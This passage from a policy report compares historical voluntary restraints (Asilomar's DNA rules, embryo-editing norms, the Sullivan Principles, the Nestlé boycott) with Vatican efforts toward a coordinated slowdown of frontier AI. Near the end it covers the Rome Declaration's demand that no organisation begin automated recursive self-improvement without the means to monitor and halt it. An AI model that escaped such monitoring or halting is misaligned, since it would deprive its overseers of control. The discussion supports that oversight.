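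An idea that emerged at the meeting helped the scientists agree on this. They could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so it would matter less that they did not know how dangerous the new organisms were. The participants also agreed to share improved strains freely, so that no laboratory would fall behind for lack of a safe one.

The NIH turned these recommendations into detailed rules in 1976. One grade of containment required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold roughly a trillion bacteria, so spilling one litre would still leave around 10,000 survivors. This helps explain why the rules also required physical barriers, and why volume mattered.

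### Who could enforce the rules

The NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withdraw its support from anyone who broke the rules. The academy's letter had relied on persuasion for seven months, but the rules had to last for years as more laboratories entered the field and the potential rewards grew. The threat of losing funding made the rules enforceable in a way the academy could not have.

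Competition tested these restrictions in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

Private companies that took no federal money, such as Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, did not have to follow the NIH rules. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none, so the NIH asked companies to comply voluntarily and later set up a way to review their plans without exposing trade secrets. Companies had reason to cooperate, because an accident or scandal could have revived the legislation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance in 1977 that applied to companies as well as universities, although the National Library of Medicine writes that none of the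 proposed federal, state or local controls became law.

Within a few years, experience suggested that the risks were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules, so the arrangement never faced much evidence of danger. If the work had proved both dangerous and profitable, voluntary compliance by industry would have been much harder to maintain.

### Who got to ask the questions

Critics have long complained that scientists defined the problem at Asilomar so that only scientists could solve it. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt. The conference's statement is almost entirely about containment. It does not discuss whether anyone should alter human genes, whether armies might use the technique, or who should own the results.

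Defenders reply that the organisers had a few days and an urgent safety problem, and that debating the future of humanity would have settled neither that question nor the safety problem. The organisers had also let reporters in, and the people raising the alarm had the most to gain from staying quiet. Berg later suggested that the technology's success owed much to this early caution, and the National Library of Medicine credits the scientists with doing much to calm public fears.

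In 1976 Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory alarmed the Cambridge city council, which suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents who did not work in the field. After months of study, the panel recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards. This showed that lay people could judge the matter, as the critics had said, although the panel reached nearly the same answer as the scientists. The critics have a stronger case about the questions that Asilomar left out. One of these, heritable genetic changes in humans, came up again forty years later.

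### The line of 2015

By then researchers had CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place and is far cheaper and easier to use than earlier tools. Most medical uses alter cells such as blood or liver cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes. Editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, so descendants can inherit the change, which is why the practice is called heritable editing.

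The US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine, the Royal Society in Britain and the Chinese Academy of Sciences convened a summit in Washington in December 2015. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter of 1974, chaired the organising committee, and Berg was a member. The committee's statement, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), approved laboratory research on embryos under legal and ethical oversight, but said that "the modified cells should not be used to establish a pregnancy". The committee called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use.

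The second condition partly answered the old complaint about Asilomar, but not enough for the Center for Genetics and Society, whose *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the summit's conclusion inconclusive. A committee can judge whether a bacterium survives outside a laboratory, but the academies did not say how anyone would recognise a consensus of society or who would announce it. The statement left regulation to each country and asked the academies to create a permanent forum for discussion. It did not ask research funders to withhold money or provide a way to find out who was editing embryos.

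### He Jiankui

On the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third baby. No academy had detected the project, and it became public because He wanted the credit.

The summit's organisers recommended an independent investigation. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they called the procedure irresponsible, citing faults including a weak medical reason, a badly designed study and a lack of transparency. But they also wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, a series of standards researchers would have to meet before editing embryos for patients. This was a reasonable plan for a technology that might one day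 prevent serious disease, but publishing it days after the announcement also suggested that He's main mistake was to go too early.

A Chinese court convicted He of illegal medical practice. He served three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. He has since resumed gene-editing research without government support, according to Foong's summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025).

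In March 2019 specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, under which countries would agree not to approve pregnancies from edited embryos unless certain conditions were met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that the director of the NIH strongly backed the call but other scientists disagreed. Thirteen gene-editing companies called heritable editing "currently inappropriate", according to BioCentury's *Gene editing companies say human germline editing 'currently inappropriate'*. All thirteen worked only on edits that patients cannot pass on to their children, so they were renouncing something they did not plan to do.

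The American academies and the Royal Society then set up an international commission, which in 2020 described the conditions under which a first clinical use might be acceptable. The organisers of a third summit, held in London in March 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", according to Biopolitical Times' *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*. Because the norm depends on several countries, it was a loss that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a host in 2015, was not among the conveners in 2018 or 2023, though Chinese scientists still sat on the 2018 committee.

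### Startups and new calls for a halt

In the summer of 2025, NPR (2025) interviewed Cathy Tie, whose new company, Manhattan Project, was the first to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. The company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes two more American startups with similar ambitions, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Preventive has money from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Bootstrap Bio advertises genes for height and intelligence. None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

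In the United States, Congress blocks trials with edited embryos through a passage of about 100 words that it adds to its spending bills every year. The passage forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider any proposal for such a trial, and a trial cannot lawfully begin without the agency's permission. Companies are already looking for ways around it. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

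In June 2026 a team under Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that it had edited human embryos not meant for pregnancy, using base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA instead of cutting both. The team found no large deletions, but most of the embryos were mosaics, in which different cells carry different DNA. Mosaics are hard to detect because clinics can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. If one cell in ten carries a harmful error and a clinic tests five, it will miss the error about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). When *Nature* published the study in September, the study's first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said that many safety questions needed answers before any clinical use, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

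Three organisations from the gene-therapy field have asked for a longer and more definite halt. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced their joint appeal in May 2025, and they repeated it that November in answer to the startups. The appeal has no legal force. Their members treat patients who are already born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business, so they would give up very little by holding back for ten years. They are like the states without nuclear weapons that signed the treaty banning them. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson asked for standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

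Some countries' rules on heritable genome editing remain unsettled. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on it in its 2024 guidelines, withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and is now consulting the public, as Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains.

### What had changed since 1974

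Scientists have respected the academies' limits on pregnancies from edited embryos more widely than He Jiankui's case suggests, since thousands of laboratories could have broken them and very few people are known to have tried. But the limits have never had the support that the 1974 halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments had.

Restraint on embryo editing requires far more people to cooperate than restraint on recombinant DNA did. In 1974 the leading figures could fit around a table, but by 2015 CRISPR was in use worldwide. Suppose that each capable laboratory has a 1% chance of breaking a norm in a given year. The chance that all of them keep it is about 82% with 20 laboratories and less than 1% with 500. Entry is also cheap. Before he co-founded Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Frontier AI looks more like 1974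 on both counts, because few companies can afford to compete.

Control of funds has moved in the opposite direction. For three decades Congress has barred federal money for most research that creates or destroys human embryos. The ban discouraged the work but left the NIH with no grants to withhold from those who did it anyway. The Columbia team's backers included a Czech institute, a Korean fund and an American company, Genomic Prediction. Universities still usually put such research through ethical review, although no law requires it, according to Megan Allyse, a bioethicist quoted in Scientific American.

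Private institutions can also restrict heritable editing through patent licences. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which licenses base editing and a newer, related technique called prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid use for heritable changes. A company that depends on those patents could lose its right to use the tools if it broke that condition. The restriction works only where the patents apply, and non-profit laboratories need no written licence for internal research.

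Commercial interest also came at a different stage. In early 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, though Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method the previous November, during the halt. The scientists agreed on the outline of the rules before there was an industry to oppose them, whereas investors have moved into embryo editing while its rules are still in dispute. The medical market is tiny, because most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples without that option. Max Berry, a biologist and entrepreneur, drew the commercial conclusion in a talk, with a slide that described germline modification as "Only for Enhancement". The larger profits would therefore come from uses with the least medical justification.

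The 1974 letter and the 2015 statement also set clear limits. The letter named two types of experiment and asked for a meeting within months to review them. The 2015 statement ruled out using edited embryos to start pregnancies but expressly allowed laboratory research. Yet when the Columbia results appeared, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" against editing embryos in American academic laboratories. Egli disagreed that the work would open the way to enhancement, pointing out that it had revealed toxic effects. The work did not break the academies' written rule, so some scientists were evidently following a stricter, unwritten one.

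It is even less clear how the restraint would end. Better editing may eventually meet the safety condition, and each improvement weakens the argument on which scientists most readily agree. The norm would then depend entirely on the condition about society, and in the eleven years since the summit no one has gained the authority to decide whether that condition has been met.

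## Religious pressure on competing companies: South Africa and infant formula

Unlike armies and university laboratories, frontier AI developers need customers and investors. In the 1970s, religious campaigners in the United States used customers and investors to press two groups of competing companies: American firms operating in South Africa and makers of infant formula. Both groups eventually accepted limits they had initially resisted.

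### A minister on the board of General Motors

South Africa's apartheid laws denied the black majority the vote, controlled where black people could live and reserved many skilled jobs for whites. By 1972 nearly 300 American corporations had subsidiaries or affiliates there. American churches owned shares in some of them and began to ask what they were profiting from. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003) describes how an Episcopalian bishop asked shareholders at General Motors' annual meeting in May 1971 to vote for the company to leave South Africa. The resolution was the first of its kind and won 1.29% of the votes. Leon Sullivan, a black Baptist minister from Philadelphia who had just joined the board after campaigners demanded that the company appoint black directors, spoke for the resolution, and the other directors snubbed him for months.

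Sullivan had used economic pressure before. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*, he helped organise 400 black ministers in a campaign that began in 1958. They told their congregations not to buy from companies that refused to hire black people for professional and managerial jobs.

After visiting South Africa in 1975, Sullivan came round to the view that American companies could start by treating their black employees better instead of leaving. In January 1976 he invited the heads of IBM and General Motors and 17 other executives to help him design a code of conduct. Twelve companies signed it on 1 March 1977: 3M, American Cyanamid, Burroughs, Caltex, Citibank, Ford, General Motors, IBM, International Harvester, Mobil, Otis Elevator and Union Carbide. They promised:

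- to end segregation in places where employees ate, washed and worked
- to follow fair employment practices for everyone
- to give equal pay for equal or comparable work
- to train black and other nonwhite employees for skilled and supervisory jobs
- to increase the number of nonwhite managers and supervisors
- to improve employees' lives outside work, for instance in housing, schools and health care

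The companies had insisted that nothing in the code should conflict with South African law. The historian Benjamin Möckel points out that the text never uses the word "apartheid" or mentions rights (Möckel, in *Die Sullivan Principles (1977)*). It also leaves out trade unions, apparently because several important companies refused to accept them.

Ford competed with General Motors, and Mobil with Caltex, but none of them was likely to lose many sales by removing a "whites only" sign. Each company also made its promise to Sullivan rather than to its rivals, which may be a useful model if competition law restricts what rivals can promise one another.

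### Why more companies signed

In June 1976 South African police fired on protesting students in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, and an uprising spread across the country. By the following spring, American students were occupying campus buildings to demand that their universities sell shares in companies with South African operations. Harvard compromised in 1977, deciding to keep its shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. It needed a way to identify these companies, and Sullivan had just published the only code available. Other universities, pension funds, cities and state legislatures adopted similar rules over the next 15 years.

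The companies responded quickly. Seidman counts 78 reporting under the code in 1977. By October 1981, 144 of about 350 American companies in the country had signed, according to Schmidt's *One Step--In the Wrong Direction* (1982). For 1985, Seidman gives 112 out of 250, while The American Prospect's *Starbucks Solution* (2001) gives 173 out of 300. According to the latter, the first signatories were tired of demonstrations and boycotts and feared that the government would force them to leave.

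Sullivan chose Arthur D. Little, a Massachusetts consulting firm, to check compliance. The signatories paid the firm about $18,000 a month, and by 1986 each company's share was between $1,200 and $8,400 a year, depending on its worldwide sales (The Christian Science Monitor, *The Sullivan Principles*, 1986). The first plan was to publish only a combined report on all the companies. Universities could not use a combined report to decide which shares to sell, so the firm began to publish a grade for each company.

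Those grades rested mostly on questionnaires that the companies filled in themselves. The firm had auditors confirm some figures, such as payrolls, but it did no research of its own and never asked employees about their experience with unions. Spending on local communities was the only promise it graded on fully verified data. Managers worked out that donations were the easiest way to raise a grade, and they competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances. Many managers' bonuses depended on the grade. An American businessman in South Africa said that some senior officers wanted the top rating on moral grounds, but "all needed the highest rating for business reasons."

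### What changed at work

According to the fifth report, from October 1981, 95% of the responding companies had desegregated all their facilities. Schmidt, an anti-apartheid campaigner as well as a scholar, used the same report to show that this could mean little, because Black and white employees rarely did the same jobs and so rarely had reason to share a locker room. Whites held 97% of management posts. Nearly all the companies said they supported their employees' right to join a union, but in 1980 only Ford and Kellogg had signed contracts with unions of African workers.

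Long-term progress was slow. Seidman reports that the share of supervisors who were not white rose from 3% to 16% between 1977 and 1993. Bernasek and Porter (1997), in *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa*, looked at hiring, wages and promotion in a sample of signatory companies and judged the code's effect "modest at best".

Black workers did find some uses for the Sullivan Principles. Sullivan added union rights to them in 1979, shortly after a South African government commission had recommended recognising black unions. *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023), which draws on interviews with former workers and organisers, describes how unions targeted multinational companies because unions abroad could put pressure on the head office. Pat Horn, who ran literacy classes for factory workers, recalled that employees of American companies generally fared better than those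 of South African ones. Other unionists saw no difference, and Seidman agrees with them. Interviews recorded decades later can't settle the disagreement, but the unions' tactic makes sense even if American companies behaved no better, because a company that has made a public promise is easier to embarrass.

### Sullivan gives up on his own code

Opponents of apartheid made a more basic objection, that the code gave companies an excuse to stay. Schmidt calculated that the signatories employed only 0.7% of South Africa's nonwhite workforce, while American companies controlled 70% of the computer market and 44% of the market for petroleum products. The companies also paid taxes to the government. Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, told Schmidt, "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable." A federation of black trade unions called the code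 camouflage for employers. When Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of big business, surveyed the largest American corporations, most of those operating in South Africa were quick to mention their good ratings.

The objection is strong, but it assumes that the companies would have left South Africa without the code. In 1977 they showed no sign of leaving. By the mid-1980s leaving was a more realistic option, and Sullivan himself was losing patience. In 1984 he added a seventh principle requiring companies to work against the laws that upheld apartheid. In May 1985 he gave the South African government two years to abolish the system.

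On 3 June 1987, three days after his deadline, Sullivan called on all American companies to leave within nine months and asked the United States to impose an embargo. The companies that had signed his code refused to follow him. The Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* quoted Allan Murray, the head of Mobil, as saying that the companies would now have to carry out the Sullivan Principles "without Sullivan". A minister who withdraws his support for a code that bears his name can't stop companies from citing it.

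Many companies were leaving anyway. More than 100 had sold their South African subsidiaries in the previous 18 months, as the economy sank, the uprising grew and Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Leaving did not always help the employees. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, complained about what happened to one South African manager who had raised his company's grade from the bottom to the top. The next day the American parent announced it had sold the company, and the new owners told him to stop running it as a charity.

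### The boycott of Nestlé

Infant formula can be deadly where parents have to mix it with dirty water or dilute it to save money. In the 1970s its makers promoted it heavily in poor countries, partly through "milk nurses", company saleswomen who advised new mothers. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, which organised church shareholders on South Africa, also pressed the American formula companies. In 1976 an order of nuns that owned shares in Bristol-Myers sued the company.

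Nestlé was the largest seller, but it was Swiss, so American churches could not easily do the same there. In July 1977 a group at a Catholic student centre at the University of Minnesota started a boycott of its products, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Action for Corporate Accountability*. The Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) ran the campaign, and the National Council of Churches endorsed it the next year. The campaigners asked Nestlé to stop promoting formula in developing countries. Their list, which the breastfeeding alliance WABA has reprinted, included an end to free supplies, milk nurses and advertising to consumers.

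Nestlé and its American competitors agreed in 1979 to follow recommendations from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the children's agency UNICEF, then went back on the agreement before a committee of Congress a few months later. In May 1981 the WHO's member states adopted an international marketing code, with only the United States voting against. The code was a recommendation that each country had to turn into law, and by the end of 1983 only 25 of 157 had adopted national codes (McGraw Hill's *Nestle*). Nestlé decided in early 1982 to issue its own instructions for applying the international code.

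### Methodists at the table and a senator as auditor

A United Methodist Church task force talked to Nestlé directly. This gave the company a religious audience willing to look at its evidence, which a boycott committee had less reason to do. Rafael Pagan, who ran Nestlé's nutrition office in Washington, said in a statement in the American Library Association's files that church leaders had examined company documents "in detail" and that Nestlé had provided them voluntarily. Nestlé had reason to publicize the churches' involvement, and Pagan's statement does not show how much the churches changed its policy.

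In 1982 Nestlé also set up an audit commission led by Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, with scientists and clergy as members. It could examine Nestlé's marketing, investigate complaints that the company was breaking the WHO code or local rules, and recommend changes. In one respect it was a better inspector than Arthur D. Little, because it accepted complaints from the boycotters. But it could not order Nestlé to do anything and had no authority over other formula makers. Nestlé created it through Pagan's office and almost certainly paid for it.

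Critics distrusted the arrangement. When Muskie praised the company's progress at a Nestlé press conference that October, Multinational Monitor's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* (1982) questioned whether the reforms were policy or public relations. But the commission sent Nestlé a long list of recommended changes the same month. The commission also won over some of the boycott's supporters, and the leaders of an American teachers' union cited it when they recommended ending the union's boycott (AFT (1983)). Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, credited the commission with a large part in settling the dispute, though Muskie was judging his own work.

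### The settlement of 1984

By December 1983 the boycott committee had narrowed its complaints to four subjects: educational materials, warnings on labels, gifts to health workers and free supplies to hospitals. Both sides asked the WHO and UNICEF what the code required on each. After six weeks of secret talks, in which UNICEF took part, Nestlé clarified its policies and the committee suspended the boycott. In their joint statement of 25 January 1984, the two sides thanked UNICEF for explaining the code (Wedgeworth and Frantz, 1984). They needed an outsider to interpret the code, but this was not arbitration, because they had not agreed to obey UNICEF. Anthropic's conditions for a pause also leave open who would interpret them.

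Once Nestlé had accepted the limits, it stood to lose sales to any competitor that ignored them. Douglas Johnson, who led INFACT, told Multinational Monitor (1984), "We now share with Nestle a mutual interest" in getting other companies to change. By singling out the market leader, campaigners had turned it into a possible ally against its rivals. That worked because the WHO code already applied to every company. Without a common standard, a boycott of a single AI developer could send its customers to a less careful one.

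The campaigners monitored Nestlé for six months and ended the boycott on 4 October 1984. The United Church of Canada's *Termination of the Nestle Boycott* (1984) praised the company as the industry's leader in following the code. But Nestlé's promise did not cover Western Europe. In 1985 INFACT, the organisation watching Nestlé, turned to General Electric and nuclear weapons, and the staff who wanted to keep working on formula left to form Action for Corporate Accountability.

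In October 1988 that group called for a new boycott, this time of both Nestlé and American Home Products, accusing them of continuing to break the code (Los Angeles Times' *Group Urges Renewal of Nestle Boycott*). By the campaigners' account, the settlement had lasted about four years. They were not neutral, but nobody else was watching the companies as closely. Some churches kept talking to Nestlé. In 2005 the British Methodist Church's advisers on ethical investment concluded that Nestlé had been responsive enough for them not to rule out owning its shares (Methodist Church's *A Review of Nestlé and Breast Milk Substitutes Marketing* (2015)).

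### What made refusal expensive

Shareholder votes did very little by themselves. The resolution at General Motors, for example, won only 1.29% of the vote. University and city investment rules did much more, because each could move a large block of shares and apply the same test year after year. Studies at the time found that a bad grade did not seriously hurt a company's share price, but head offices still pushed their managers for good grades. The threat therefore seems to have worked more through anxiety and concern for reputation than through financial losses.

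Customers had power over Nestlé because it sold coffee and other branded goods that people could easily replace. An earlier boycott of Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the Vietnam War, had achieved little. Möckel attributes this mainly to how few of Dow's products ordinary people bought.

The possibility of legislation put pressure on companies in both campaigns. American companies in South Africa feared that Congress would act if they did not, and Nestlé attended the hearings of 1980 only under threat of a subpoena. Seidman argues that the companies in South Africa accepted Sullivan's moderate code, and its later additions, because activists kept rejecting it and demanding complete withdrawal. AI developers may likewise accept a church's modest limits only if other groups are demanding a ban.

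### Whether AI developers face the same pressure

Frontier developers face some of these pressures in weaker forms. Churches can file resolutions at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, but the founders hold shares with extra votes, so a resolution on slowing down would probably fail as badly as the bishop's did. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would give universities and pension funds another company to invest in or avoid, but they would first need a standard to grade companies against. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed at the Vatican in 2020, sets out general principles that investors would need to turn into specific tests.

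Customers could leave an AI developer more easily than most of Nestlé's could change their habits, since switching chatbots takes minutes. Business customers are harder to recruit for a boycott, because they build the models into their own products. The grievance is also harder to explain. Seidman cites research finding that international campaigns do best when they concern either bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short and clear chain of blame, or unequal treatment under the law. Harm to a child from a chatbot fits the first category, but a training run that might lead to a dangerous system several years from now fits neither. The threat of American legislation is also weaker as long as President Trump opposes a slowdown.

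Neither code required companies to stop making their main product. General Motors could follow all of the Sullivan Principles and still build cars. Nestlé gave up some ways of promoting formula but could still sell it. The demand to leave South Africa came closer to a demand to stop, and most companies resisted it until the country became a bad place to do business. Even then, they were giving up only one modest market. The 144 signatories of 1981 had about 83,000 employees there, fewer than 600 each on average.

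A developer that paused training would delay the product that its future sales and value to investors depend on. Religious investors and customers might win rules on selling chatbots to children or testing models before release, which resemble what Sullivan and the boycotters obtained. To sustain a pause in a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to threaten each developer with a loss as large as its gain from racing while the others paused. Neither campaign threatened companies with a loss close to that size.

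## The Vatican and AI companies, 2016 to 2026

The Vatican has been talking to technology companies for about ten years, but unlike the churches that pressed Nestlé with the support of a boycott, it has not threatened to take away anyone's money or customers. In July 2026, staff from three frontier developers attended a meeting on papal property that called for a coordinated slowdown. No developer is known to have accepted a limit because the Vatican asked for one.

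### Private talks and the Rome Call

Contact began under Pope Francis with the Minerva Dialogues, regular private meetings where church and technology leaders discussed developments in AI. The Star's *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI* (2026), first published in The New York Times, describes them as part of a decade of Vatican work on the value of the human being in the age of AI. Their influence, like that of Pugwash, is hard to trace, and they may have done more to inform the Vatican than to change the companies. In June 2024 Francis urged G7 leaders to regulate AI and ban lethal autonomous weapons.

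The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, launched a public pledge called the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian minister for innovation signed it with the Academy, and the networking company Cisco joined in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

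The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The pledge had no deadlines, inspectors or penalties, and did not address how fast companies should develop AI. In Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), the Academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, said the pledge was finding "very strong confirmation" in the current debate. The debate may confirm the principles, but that doesn't show that signing the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

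Microsoft gave up very little by signing the Rome Call. In 2018 it had published six principles of its own: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each has a close counterpart in the Call.

Facial recognition is a better test, because the Rome Call singled it out as needing regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after the signing, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to American police until Congress passed a law on it. These were real limits, but Amazon, which had not signed the Rome Call, suspended police use of its software the same week. The protests then spreading across the United States over the police killing of George Floyd explain the timing far better than the Rome Call does.

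The pledge did not slow the race, and Microsoft could compete with Google without breaking it. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

### The encyclical of May 2026

Leo XIV identified AI as one of humanity's biggest challenges within days of his election in May 2025. The next month, executives from leading AI companies came to Rome for a conference on ethics and corporate governance, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope*. The second day took place in the Apostolic Palace, and in a message published by the Vatican (2025), Leo called the choice of venue a clear sign that the Church wanted to take part in such discussions.

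Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is dated 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. In the new encyclical, Leo XIV wrote that power concentrated in a few hands "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". He also called for robust regulation and a slowdown, according to Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*.

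Leo's central demand was that AI be "disarmed". In his address at the launch on 25 May, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), he explained that this meant freeing AI from the thinking that makes it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament.

The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear arms treaty can limit how many warheads each side keeps, and inspectors can count them, whereas Leo's explanation of "disarmed" concerns the purposes AI serves. A developer could therefore agree with him and continue training without slowing down.

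A moral appeal puts little pressure on executives who can praise it without changing anything, as Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, showed in his response to Pope Leo. In September Leo criticised technology executives who wanted no guardrails on AI and remarked that Nvidia had resisted outside regulation. Huang answered that the Pope was "asking all the right questions" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang responds to Pope Leo's AI safety criticism*).

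Leo had invited one developer to the launch. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the audience that AI companies work "inside a set of incentives and constraints" that can conflict with doing the right thing (quoted in Wagman, 2026). Leo thanked Olah for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together". He added that the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace the experts.

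Olah's remark described the problem candidly but did not commit Anthropic to anything. In June the company published its conditions for a pause, but it based its argument on Claude's growing share of its development work rather than on the encyclical, and it had accepted no new limit.

### The commission and the Castel Gandolfo assembly

Leo also created a commission on AI inside the Vatican. According to Fortune (2026), its job is to help Vatican bodies share information about their AI projects and to set policies for the Holy See's own use of AI. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) lists the seven bodies at the commission's first meeting, on 17 June. Four were dicasteries, the Vatican's equivalent of ministries, and three were papal academies.

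The Secretariat of State, which runs the Vatican's diplomacy, is not on the list, so the Pope would probably need to bring in his diplomats before the commission could negotiate with anyone. The commission is well placed to study AI and advise him, but it has no authority over developers.

The assembly at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence outside Rome, came closer to bringing rivals together. More than 200 people met there from 14 to 16 July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, specialists in nuclear weapons, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). According to Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026), 30 laureates and 20 leading AI experts attended. Pugwash helped to organise the assembly (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial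 Intelligence and Nuclear War*, 2026).

The participants adopted what became known as the Rome Declaration, which the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) gives in full. Three of its requests concern developers directly:

- Developers should publish the principles that guide their models, and be liable if the models don't follow them.
- No organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it.
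- Governments, companies and international organisations should "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms such as verification and outside evaluations.

This went much further than the Rome Call, because it dealt with the speed of development and the need to verify a slowdown. But the participants asked for the means to slow down together later, not for any company to slow down now. The rule on self-improvement lets a developer go ahead if it can monitor and stop its systems, and the declaration doesn't specify who would judge whether it can. Anthropic had said in June that full self-improvement had not happened yet, so developers could accept the rule without stopping anything they were doing.

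It is also unclear whether the companies' staff supported the text. The declaration says the participants adopted it but lists no signatories, and an expert who attends a conference usually can't make commitments for their employer.

On 29 July, less than two weeks after the assembly, more than 1,300 developers and corporate leaders appealed to the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Their request resembles the one in the Rome Declaration, but Anthropic had already written about verification in June, so the idea may just as easily have come to Castel Gandolfo from the companies. Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, wrote that the declaration's practical value "will depend on what follows".

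The declaration ends with a line from the 1955 statement that led to Pugwash. Pugwash's argument against missile defences took eight years to go from a conference paper to a treaty, and the people at Castel Gandolfo thought they had much less time than that.

### The October meeting

On 30 October the Pontifical Academy for Life held a meeting on AI at the Vatican with the Future of Life Institute, which had asked in 2023 for a six-month pause and had already taken part in AI talks at the Vatican in 2025. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) described the October meeting as a chance for the Vatican's new commission to hear from experts.

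Those experts were mostly critics of the industry's direction. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes two of them. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, said the Vatican could help steer AI onto a "pro-human path". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said developers must turn away from building superhuman machines before it is too late. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also spoke, mentions in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) that Tegmark had recommendations for what the commission might put forward. None of the speakers in these accounts works for a frontier developer. The meeting could influence what the Vatican asks for, but it was not a place to get a company's agreement.

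Leo told the guests that he thought they shared a certain unease and that not enough was being done. He makes five points in the official text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), and calls the last perhaps the most urgent. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that "what we currently need are institutions capable of putting these principles into practice". He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, with remedies for people whom AI harms.

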